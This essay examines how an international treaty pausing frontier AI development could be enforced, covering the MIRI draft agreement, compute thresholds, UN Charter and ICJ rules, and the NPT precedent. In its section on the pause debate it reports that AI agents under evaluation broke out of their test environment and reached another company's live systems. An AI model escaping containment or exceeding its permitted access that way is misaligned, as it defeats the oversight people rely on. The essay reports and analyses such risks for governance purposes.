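# Enforcing an international treaty that pauses AI development: legitimacy, international law and the role of courts

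## What a pause treaty is, and the rules of international law it would rest on

A pause treaty is a binding agreement between states to stop developing artificial intelligence (AI) beyond a stated limit, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. Several research groups have proposed one. As of December 2026 no such treaty is in force, so how states would enforce one can only be inferred from draft texts, general rules of international law, and how states have responded to violations of other treaties.

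Most proposals target training, in which a company runs thousands of chips for months to set an AI model's internal numbers (its weights). Inference comes afterwards, when the finished model answers a question or carries out a task. Training the most capable models of the day, the "frontier" models, takes so much hardware that a government could plausibly find and count it.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes a typical regime, modelled on a draft agreement from November 2025. States would prohibit training runs above a training threshold, a limit on the number of computing operations (FLOP) used to train one model. They would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, use hardware mechanisms to check that nobody trains prohibited models there, and track chip production so that new chips go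 only to these centres. They would also restrict research that makes the threshold less effective, such as work on more capable general-purpose AI or on spreading one training run over many sites. This last duty is the most intrusive because it limits what scientists may study as well as what companies may build.

People could keep using existing models, on the premise that these are not catastrophically dangerous. If developers created catastrophically dangerous models, states would have to monitor inference as well, because a ban on training alone would not prevent harm from models that already exist. States could do this by detecting forbidden uses, such as biological weapons development, or by verifying that chips run only approved models.

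### The argument over whether to pause

Advocates of a pause believe that developers are making AI more capable faster than they are learning to control it. Their most vivid evidence is from July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) reports that a UN-mandated panel called the episode an early warning of one route to loss of human control. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had already pointed to internal evidence of "recursive self-improvement", AI that trains its own successors. According to Gizmodo, the company thought that slowing AI worldwide "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible.

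That "if" is the reason for wanting a treaty. McKee notes that in September 2026 the leaders of the largest laboratories said publicly that the pace is too fast and that none of them can slow down alone. A company that stops alone loses customers and staff to one that continues, and a government that stops its own companies worries that they will lose out to foreign ones in the same way. The obvious solution is an agreement in which each stops on condition that the others do.

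Advocates also claim public support. Krueger (2026) argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that American voters want a pause on AI itself and that the way to get one is to target the chips. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) quotes an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the pace is about right and 8% said it is too slow. The question was about speed, however, and someone can think AI is developing too fast without wanting an international halt.

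The first argument against a pause is that it would delay whatever good the next models might do. That loss is close to certain, while the catastrophe a pause is meant to prevent is disputed. Even the Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026), an essay in favour of strong international rules, describes apocalyptic claims as unproven. It also reports the fear that badly designed rules would push research elsewhere and protect the leading companies.

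A pause strengthens the worry about incumbents, because it freezes the ranking of companies along with the technology. Ramos, in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, objects to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's proposed version of a slowdown, partly because, she argues, an oversight body run by the companies would let those who profit from AI decide how much risk everyone else must accept. A treaty between states would meet part of her objection about who governs, but only if the companies did not write the treaty.

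Officials in Washington fear that binding limits would weaken American firms while Chinese ones carry on. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tests this most directly. It estimates that Chinese laboratories trail American ones by six to seven months, and would trail by 13 to 14 if they could not benefit from American work, for instance by training on the outputs of American models or copying methods that American laboratories have already proven. When the leader slows down, the follower has less to copy. The analysis concludes that limits on American laboratories' computing power would reduce the US lead but probably not eliminate it. This weakens the objection that any slowdown hands China the lead, but it also suggests that the United States could regulate on its own without a treaty. The analysis covers only partial slowdowns, so it is weak evidence about the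 effects of a ten-year halt.

The hardest objection to answer seems to be that a country could cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a verified five-year pause in which each side declares its computing power and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Such an agreement lasts only while each country would have time to respond after discovering that the other had secretly moved ahead. That time can shrink even if everyone complies, because the stock of chips keeps growing during the pause. A country that cheated later would therefore need less time to get past the most advanced AI allowed under the pause than if it had cheated on the first day.

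### The "hardwired pause"

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause, which would stop frontier training for perhaps ten years by targeting the chips themselves. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the proposal to Nautilus.

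Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models, such as those Nvidia sells today, and make inference-only chips instead. These run finished models efficiently but restrict the operations that training needs. Designers could go further and build chips that run only models which have passed a safety standard. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, give the example of a circuit with the architecture and weights of one approved model fixed into it. Such chips already exist but sell poorly because frontier models go out of date so quickly, a problem that a pause would remove. As factories produced inference-only chips, states would phase out the old ones. If the plan worked, the growth in hardware that threatens Plan A would no longer help anyone who cheated.

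The plan depends on a very concentrated supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print advanced chips, and it buys its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. A handful of governments could therefore cut off the supply of new chips. China has come closest to building the whole chain at home but, in Fithian's view, is still not very close.

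States would also have to register nearly all the training-capable chips already in use and verify that nobody uses them for training. Fithian thinks most would be easy to find, because businesses report expensive equipment to the tax authorities to deduct it. He also argues that inspectors would not need to catch every violation. Nobody could detect one person training a small model on one computer, but that would not advance the frontier. He estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and a cheat would have to disguise an even larger operation for the whole period.

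These claims come from people promoting a plan, and they attach caveats to it. In the English version of the essay, which Mint carried, they accept that hiding a violation could become easier as training methods grow more efficient, and that a pause might fail without a complete enough census of existing chips. They add that the developers of the approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stop them. The verification tools are still being developed.

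The most important assumption for enforcement is that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other is doing so. Fithian told Nautilus that outsiders could slow down a superpower that refused to pause, but that imposing a pause on one would be much harder than getting its agreement.

### Where matters stood in December 2026

Neither superpower has agreed to anything like a pause treaty. The laboratories have gone furthest, at least in their public statements. According to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026), Amodei called in September for developers to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls,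 an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no other state is part of it.

A week earlier, 22 leaders from 20 states and the European Commission had issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. It does not call for a pause. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026)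 pointed out that the declaration is not binding and that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it. Russia had not signed either, so none of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council supported the declaration at its launch.

In late September the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they agreed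 humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details of their content or timing (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

The presidents discussed AI, but press accounts of the trip describe no separate session of the dialogue, so whether the November exchange took place depends on whether the summit itself counts. Either way, talks about guardrails do not create a duty to stop training AI systems.

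### Consent, force and courts

A treaty would create such a duty, but only for the states that join it. The basic rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. The United States never ratified the Convention but accepts many of its provisions as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. The Permanent Court of International Justice applied this rule long before the Convention, in a 1923 ruling against Germany. In 1921 Germany had refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal because the ship was carrying munitions to Poland, and Germany wanted to stay neutral in Poland's war with Soviet Russia. But Germany had promised in the Treaty of Versailles to keep the canal open, and the court reasoned that a state exercises its sovereignty, rather than giving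 it up, when it makes such a promise.

Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a non-party without that state's consent. France once argued that the Treaty of Versailles had abolished the customs-free zones around Geneva. The same court ruled in 1932 that the treaty did not bind Switzerland, which was not a party, except as far as Switzerland had accepted it. Under Article 35, a non-party takes on an obligation only if the parties intend to create it and the non-party accepts it expressly and in writing. The Netherlands, for example, could stay out of a pause treaty but accept in writing a duty under it to withhold ASML's machines from violators. The treaty would not restrict AI training by a state that accepted no obligations. A treaty affects companies mainly through the laws of the states where they operate.

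The UN Charter limits the use of force against a state that refuses to pause AI development. Article 2(4) forbids members to threaten or use force against another state, with two exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and Chapter VII allows the Security Council to authorise force, as well as impose sanctions, to maintain or restore international peace and security. All of these rules applied after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The invasion violated Article 2(4). Kuwait could defend itself and ask others for help, a right that the Council affirmed within days. In November the Council authorised states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" unless Iraq left by 15 January 1991.

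A training run does not look much like an armed attack, so the UN Security Council is a more natural route than self-defence for enforcing a pause treaty. But any of the Council's five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto enforcement action.

The Security Council's binding decisions override conflicting treaties, because Article 103 of the UN Charter gives obligations under the Charter priority over those under any other agreement. In 1992, Britain and the United States wanted Libya to surrender two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie. Libya wanted to deal with them at home and relied on a 1971 aviation treaty that arguably allowed it to. The Council ordered Libya to meet the demand for their surrender. The International Court of Justice then refused to grant Libya interim protection because, on a preliminary view, the Council's order prevailed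 over the treaty. The Council could likewise reinforce a pause treaty or override it.

Finally, the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have consented, through a special agreement, a clause in a treaty or a general declaration made in advance. This rule applies however serious the accusation. When the Democratic Republic of the Congo accused Rwanda of genocide, among other wrongs, the court found in 2006 that it had no jurisdiction because Rwanda had not consented. The United States withdrew its general declaration in the 1980s, and China has none in force. No court could therefore rule on a claim by one that the other had broken a pause treaty, unless the treaty included a clause sending disputes to a court or both countries agreed to use one later.

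### Lawful and legitimate

An act is legal if the law permits it. Legitimacy concerns whether an institution or an act is entitled to compliance or acceptance, and theorists disagree about what confers that entitlement. An act can be legitimate without being legal, or legal without being legitimate. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop the persecution of Kosovo's Albanians, although the Security Council had not authorised the campaign and no NATO member had suffered an armed attack. An independent commission under Richard Goldstone and Carl Tham called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". Russia and China, among others, never accepted that verdict.

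The same region provides the reverse case, a legally binding measure whose result many thought indefensible. In 1991 the UN Security Council used its Chapter VII powers to ban arms deliveries to the whole of Yugoslavia. The ban still applied after Bosnia became independent, and it hurt the Bosnian government most, because the government had few weapons and its opponents had inherited the Yugoslav army's stocks. In December 1992 the General Assembly urged the Council to exempt Bosnia.

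A pause could lack either legality or legitimacy. If a few states seized chips from a reckless developer abroad, they would be acting unlawfully, though much of the world might approve. If the United States and China got the UN Security Council to pass a legally valid resolution that froze everyone else's AI at a level below their own, it would bind every UN member, but many would resent it.

Three questions therefore apply to any attempt to enforce a pause, and to each older case that might serve as a model. Whom does the rule bind? What countermeasures, sanctions or force may other states use against a state or company that defies it? Who judges whether anyone has broken it?

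## The draft superintelligence agreement of November 2025: what it forbids and who decides

*The Closing Window* modelled its typical regime on a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. MIRI's researchers expect that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would kill everyone if it were built with present methods. MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the draft in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft has fifteen articles, each with a commentary, and is detailed enough to read as a lawyer would read a treaty.

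The drafters call their text illustrative and most of its numbers guesses, and they expect governments to spread its contents over several agreements. They cite many older treaties as precedents, but warn that a precedent shows only that states can adopt a mechanism, not that it will work. They accept that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, imposing costs on industry and risking leaks of sensitive information. They judged that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to sign.

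### The ban

Under Article I, each party promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to stop everyone within its jurisdiction from doing so. Nobody knows how close a developer could safely get to superintelligence, so the parties also renounce activities that "materially advance" toward it. They must assist, or at least not impede, other parties' reasonable measures against such development in non-party states. The first article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which served as a model, requires less of nuclear-armed parties, which promise not to hand over weapons or help others acquire them.

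The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could hardly test for that, so enforcement depends on a presumption in Article II. If a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation, the parties must assume that it was trying to create superintelligence. An accuser then has to prove how much computing the developer used, but not its intent. The text gives the developer no way to rebut the presumption. The presumption would apply even to a laboratory that trained an oversized weather model without permission. The assumed aim would then help to justify protective action, the draft's term for sabotage, seizure or military action against prohibited AI development.

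Most of the articles are in the present tense ("Each Party does not develop"). The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a version of Article I that is part of a "Treaty" and uses "shall", the usual word for a binding duty. Negotiators would probably prefer "shall", because a government that broke the agreement could claim that the present tense only described its policy.

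### Limits on training, chips and research

The prohibitions that inspectors could check are numerical. Article IV sorts training runs by the number of computing operations they use. The last column of the table shows how long 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take to reach each limit, at the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to about a week |
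| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than two years |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited | More than ten weeks |

The draft sets a lower limit for existing models because, by mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Governments cannot recall published weights, but they can try to stop anyone from substantially improving the models.

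In the middle band, a state reports the run to an international technical body before it starts and gives the body's staff supervised access to all the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must then each approve the run in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list. If the model shows worrying abilities during training, the technical body can order a pause. It can also make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴.

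The draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is far below what today's best models used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft estimates that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025, the first of them GPT-4. The best available starting point for estimating the current frontier is Fithian's estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If each chip only matched an H100, the training used at least 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit. This is a rough calculation from an outsider's estimate, but even a large error would leave today's best models far above what the draft would let anyone train.

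The draft agreement sets a low limit on training compute because developers keep getting more out of the same hardware. On past trends, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2027 should be considerably better than one trained with the same amount in 2025. The paper describes limiting abilities directly as preferable, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The paper also acknowledges that nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and that new methods that improve ability by using more compute for inference could make a limit on training less effective.

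Article V requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Owners keep their chips and can still use them for permitted work, remotely if necessary. A lower threshold would slow cheating further, but it would begin to affect ordinary users and require inspectors to look for clusters that are very hard to find.

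Even with the limit at 16, the draft seems to require more than its authors think possible. Article V gives each party 120 days to locate, inventory and consolidate every covered cluster, but in an appendix on finding chips, the authors expect authorities to need about two years to register the smallest clusters. A government that did its best would therefore probably be in breach after four months, and would depend on others not to object. A final text would need a longer deadline or a duty to make reasonable efforts.

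Continued research would make limits on chips less and less effective, so Article VIII restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, remains unrestricted if it does not advance general abilities. The technical body classes each restricted activity as either controlled, which means that states monitor it, or prohibited. A party must not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, and must punish people who carry it out. The United States and China could interview researchers in neighbouring fields and place auditors inside risky organisations. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable.

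The paper proposing the agreement describes restrictions on research as "controversial and normally a bad idea", and accepts that governments could abuse central control of chips and the tracking of scientists. It argues that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. That argument depends on how likely superintelligence is, whereas governments could abuse their power to track scientists as soon as they had it.

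The draft mainly controls training, so it depends on taking effect before AI models can substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. In August 2025, its authors thought it was not obvious that existing models could do so. Anthropic's more recent claims about AI that trains its successors cast doubt on that assessment. If the claims are right, states would also need to monitor inference, which the authors expect to be harder and more invasive.

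### Two governments in charge

Article III creates the Coalition Technical Body and an Executive Council above it. The Council begins with two members, the United States and China. It sets policy and the budget, approves challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of suspected sites), and appoints the Technical Body's Director-General for four years. The Council acts only by consensus, so each member can block any of its decisions. Each member can also veto a decision of the Technical Body without the other's agreement.

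The rules can change in three ways:

- **Routine changes.** The technical body revises definitions, thresholds and inspection methods, and its revisions stand unless a member of the Executive Council vetoes them.
- **Urgent changes.** The Director-General can alter the training limits, the chip limit or the boundaries of restricted research at once if delay would be a security risk. After thirty days the change lapses unless the Executive Council approves it.
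- **Amendments.** Under Article XIV, the Executive Council sends a proposed amendment to all parties with an explanation. The amendment takes effect when the Executive Council's own members agree.

The other parties cannot vote on amendments. They can suggest amendments, which the Executive Council must consider but need not adopt, and they can attend a review conference every three years. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that revisions "require substantial support from the parties", but paragraph 4 of the article, which is the text that would bind states, contains no such requirement.

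The MIRI draft would let two states bind all the others. A treaty may give some of its members this power, but it is unusual. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, an amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Amendments to the UN Charter, for example, bind every member once two thirds of the members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified them.

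The United States and China would also decide when the pause ends. The draft has no end date and sets no conditions for lifting the ban. Outside the treaty text, the authors discuss some possible conditions, including a years-long record of success in aligning AI with human intentions. Making any of them binding would require an amendment, which either country could block, so either could keep the pause in force for as long as it liked. The authors consider this a strength because neither government could weaken the rules on its own under pressure.

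The drafters defend this concentration of power partly on practical grounds. They argue that AI changes quickly, that a small body can act quickly, and that no agreement would work without the two countries that lead the field. They expect that other powerful states may join the Executive Council, but they leave the choice of states to negotiation. The draft has no admission procedure, and changing the governance structure requires an amendment, so existing members would choose any new ones once the agreement was in force.

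### What a third state accepts

If Brazil joined, it would have no seat on the Executive Council, though it might be invited to join a debate. It would have to declare and consolidate its large chip clusters, allow continuous monitoring, and get the technical body's approval before moving AI chips. A Brazilian company wanting to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. The technical body would pass everything it learned in Brazil, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. It could also require chips to have a remote switch so that the Executive Council could disable them if inspectors could not verify their use.

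The rules could then become stricter without Brazil's consent. The chip limit might have to fall from 16 H100s to eight, according to the paper. If the technical body lowered the limit and neither superpower objected, a Brazilian university with twelve H100s would have to put them under monitoring. Brazil could leave the agreement on a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters.

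In return, Brazil could keep and buy AI chips, with a presumption that sales between parties will be approved. It would not contribute to the regular budget, which members of the Executive Council fund. It would have a representative in the division that draws the boundaries of restricted research, which is the clearest voice the draft gives to an ordinary party. It could also request an inspection of another state, and would have a say in which inspectors carried out a challenge inspection on its own territory.

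Countries that stayed out would also face pressure to join. In a post on countries outside the agreement, MIRI proposes to attract them with access to the coalition's computing clusters and help with costs, and to penalise holdouts by banning imports of their AI services. Under Article VI, parties would normally refuse to sell non-parties AI chips or chipmaking equipment. These restrictions bind only the parties, so they impose no treaty duty on non-parties. But a country that needs modern chips would have little real choice about joining, so its consent would be legally valid but have little political legitimacy. States without nuclear weapons have long complained of a similar inequality in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

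MIRI also acknowledges that small countries might hesitate because monitoring would cost them a lot relative to their economies, and that a pause that doesn't cover every country cannot fully remove the risk. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its political status could keep it from joining. Scher and colleagues suggest it could declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and admit inspectors. It already does much the same for nuclear material, under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

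### Accuser and judge

A party that suspects another of a breach first asks it for an explanation. If the reply, due within days, does not settle the matter, the accuser can take it to the Executive Council, which can gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and order a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council finds a violation, Article XI, paragraph 3, lists four things it may do:

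- require additional monitoring or restrictions on the state's AI activities;
- require the state to give up AI hardware;
- call for sanctions;
- recommend that parties take protective action.

The violator must accept monitoring and surrender its chips if told to, but other states only receive a call or a recommendation, and the paragraph does not oblige them to impose sanctions. The list also does not specify what the sanctions would be, how long they would last or what the violator must do to have them lifted.

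The Executive Council can both open an investigation and decide whether a violation occurred. Its members can also bring complaints. For example, the United States could accuse Brazil of a violation using evidence from American intelligence, and would then be one of the two members deciding the case. The agreement does not require the United States to step aside, and it gives Brazil no right to appeal.

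The arrangement fails in the opposite direction when the suspect is a member of the Executive Council. A challenge inspection needs consensus, so China could block one on its own territory. A finding of violation seems to need consensus too, because the text requires it for all "proactive" decisions, a word it does not define, and makes no exception for an accused member. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the cited model for these inspections, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's Executive Council vote to stop it.

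MIRI suggests that the Executive Council could serve as a "neutral arbitrator". It could plausibly play that role in a dispute between Brazil and Argentina. But the gravest breach would be a secret AI project by one of the superpowers, and the other could then rely only on its own intelligence gathering and whatever action it was prepared to take alone.

The draft gives no court a role. The commentary on Article XI mentions the International Court of Justice only to describe the Chemical Weapons Convention, which encourages states to refer disputes to that court. A footnote to Article IX suggests that parties might extend the definition of crimes against humanity in the statute of the International Criminal Court to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. That would be a separate change in the law, and the suggestion has no effect within the agreement.

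The draft agreement does not forbid litigation. Parties that have accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction by general declaration, such as Japan and the Netherlands, might be able to bring disputes with each other to the court if the conditions in their declarations allow it. The United States and China have no such declarations in force, so they could not use this route against each other.

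### Two other designs

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), spread power more widely but left enforcement mostly unspecified. It also set the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation from 10²¹, and it banned possessing and using models above the limit as well as developing them. MIRI estimates that GPT-4's training used more than ten times the limit, so governments would have had to withdraw a product that was already on sale. All parties would have met in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. They would have negotiated later over an agency to verify compliance, which could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

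Miotti's draft lists no sanctions. States would report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council and settle disputes under Article 33 of the UN Charter, by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. Those means include arbitration and courts, but both sides must agree to use them, so a violator could refuse.

The third design, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, is a conditional treaty rather than a general halt to development. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a training threshold that only identifies which models need close scrutiny, and would examine those models during development. If they judged a model's risk unacceptable, the states would have to make sure that its development stopped. Existential Risk Observatory, the organisation behind the proposal,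 likewise considers American and Chinese participation necessary.

This would put the decision to pause with technical specialists, and it would sacrifice less if the models turned out to be safe. It would also depend on tests that are not yet good enough. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe, and they note that China had no official national institute when they wrote. Their recommendations include no procedure for cases where an American institute finds a model too dangerous and its Chinese counterpart does not. Individual states would remain in charge of enforcement, so a government that disagreed with a verdict against its own company would be responsible for carrying it out.

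## The nuclear non-proliferation bargain and the conditions of a legitimate pause

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would decide how strict the pause is and when it ends, and every other party would be bound by their decisions. States have accepted a similarly unequal arrangement before. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons while the others promise never to acquire them. About 190 states have joined, and many have complained about the terms ever since.

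### Two promises in return for giving up the bomb

The NPT defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other parties renounce nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the parties to share it, and Article VI obliges every party to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament.

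Neither promise sets an amount or a deadline. In the 1970s the main exporters formed a group that restricts sales of the most sensitive technology, such as uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Many developing countries think these restrictions break Article IV. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of the warheads they held at the height of the Cold War, but all five states still have arsenals. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026.

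The NPT originally ran for 25 years, after which a majority of its parties could extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. Renewal gave the non-nuclear states their best chance to demand progress on disarmament. Indonesia and several other non-aligned countries wanted rolling 25-year periods, which would have given them that chance again. The nuclear-weapon states wanted an indefinite extension, and more than a hundred states came to support it. In May 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote.

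The deal also included stronger reviews every five years, a list of disarmament aims that included a test-ban treaty by 1996, and a resolution on creating a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty on time, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East still has no such zone. The non-nuclear states had given up their control over renewal in exchange for promises they could not enforce.

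India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its politicians have complained most bluntly of unequal treatment. In 1998, the year India tested several nuclear weapons, Jaswant Singh, soon to be foreign minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid". Ten years later the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its ban on nuclear exports to countries that do not accept full inspections. India kept its weapons and still gained access to the technology that Article IV of the treaty offers to states that renounce them. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has signed it.

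### The Marshall Islands go to court

In 2014 the Marshall Islands tried to enforce the promise of disarmament through the International Court of Justice. The United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests there between 1946 and 1958, when it administered the islands. The Marshall Islands filed applications against all nine nuclear-armed states, arguing that they had failed to negotiate disarmament in good faith. It relied on Article VI of the NPT against the treaty's parties and on customary law against the other states. The court's 1996 advisory opinion supported its argument, because the judges had unanimously found that states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion as well as pursue them.

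Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, and none of the other six agreed to take part. In October 2016 the court dismissed the three remaining cases without deciding whether anyone had broken the duty to negotiate. It held that no legal dispute existed when the Marshall Islands applied, because the country's earlier statements had been too general for the three governments to know that it was accusing them of a breach. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

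Since 2017, Britain's declaration accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice has excluded cases about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states in the NPT also consent and take part. A state that wanted to challenge how the superpowers ran a pause would be in an even weaker position, because the MIRI draft contains no promise like the NPT's Article VI that it could sue over and no clause that sends disputes to a court.

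### State consent and democratic authorisation

The NPT has lasted, but states may obey an institution that has no right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* calls such an institution a merely effective, or de facto, authority, as distinct from a legitimate one, which has that right. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, explains what the right to rule means for international bodies. Officials must be morally justified in making rules and penalising breaches, and the states and people they address must have a reason to comply that does not depend on liking each rule. For example, a club member who agreed to follow the club's rules has such a reason to follow even the silly ones. Similarly, a legitimate pause would give a government a reason to respect the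 training threshold even if it thought the number too low.

A pause can be legitimate without being fully just. States disagree about what justice requires, so they would never support any common institution if each insisted on its own ideal of justice.

On the simplest account, an institution is legitimate if states consented to create it through the recognised procedures of international law. The NPT does very well by this measure. But many of the governments that consent to treaties are undemocratic and abuse their citizens' rights, and Buchanan and Keohane argue that such governments cannot confer a legitimacy they lack. They also reject requiring every state's consent as a way to protect weak states from strong ones, arguing that this would give every tyranny a veto and that weak states have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than inside them.

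Consent also counts for less when a country would lose a lot by refusing, as one that needs AI chips would. According to Besson's *The Authority of International Law* (2009), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz holds that consent can create a duty to obey an authority only if that authority meets the other conditions of legitimacy anyway.

Democratic authorisation looks more promising. One version counts only the consent of democratic states. Buchanan and Keohane consider this consent normally necessary but insufficient, partly because voters have very little control over officials at the end of a long chain of delegation and democracies tend to ignore foreigners. They reject a second version, which would give everyone in the world an equal say, because there is no world electorate and no federation of states that could fairly stand in for one.

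The history of the NPT shows both problems. American voters could punish their government for its nuclear policy, but the Marshallese, who had lived with the fallout from American nuclear tests, could not. They were still under American administration when states negotiated the treaty, and had no government of their own to consult. India, the world's largest democracy, has also always refused to join.

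*Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Thomas Christiano, argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even without democracy or a fair founding agreement. It opposes global democracy for now on the ground that citizens of different states can still treat each other justly without a common legal order that deeply erodes sovereignty. Superintelligence would make that argument harder to defend, because if one laboratory could endanger everyone on earth, people elsewhere would have a much stronger claim to a say over what it does.

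### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in submitting their will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is normally legitimate if its subjects would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, gives the example of a sick man who knows nothing about medicine and does better by taking what his doctor prescribes. The same doctor may have no authority over a patient who is a better physician.

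Authority can also come from solving a coordination problem. Drivers need someone to decide which side of the road to use, and that person need not know more than they do. Once the rule exists, it replaces the reasons each driver might have weighed before.

On this account, the NPT could have authority over one state and not another. Argentina and Brazil each had a nuclear programme that worried the other, and each was probably safer once both had given them up. India, with a nuclear-armed China next door, concluded that it was safer with a bomb. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory and joined the NPT in 1994, and Russia later invaded. It is disputed whether Ukraine could have taken control of those weapons, but it is hard to be confident that joining served it better than the alternative.

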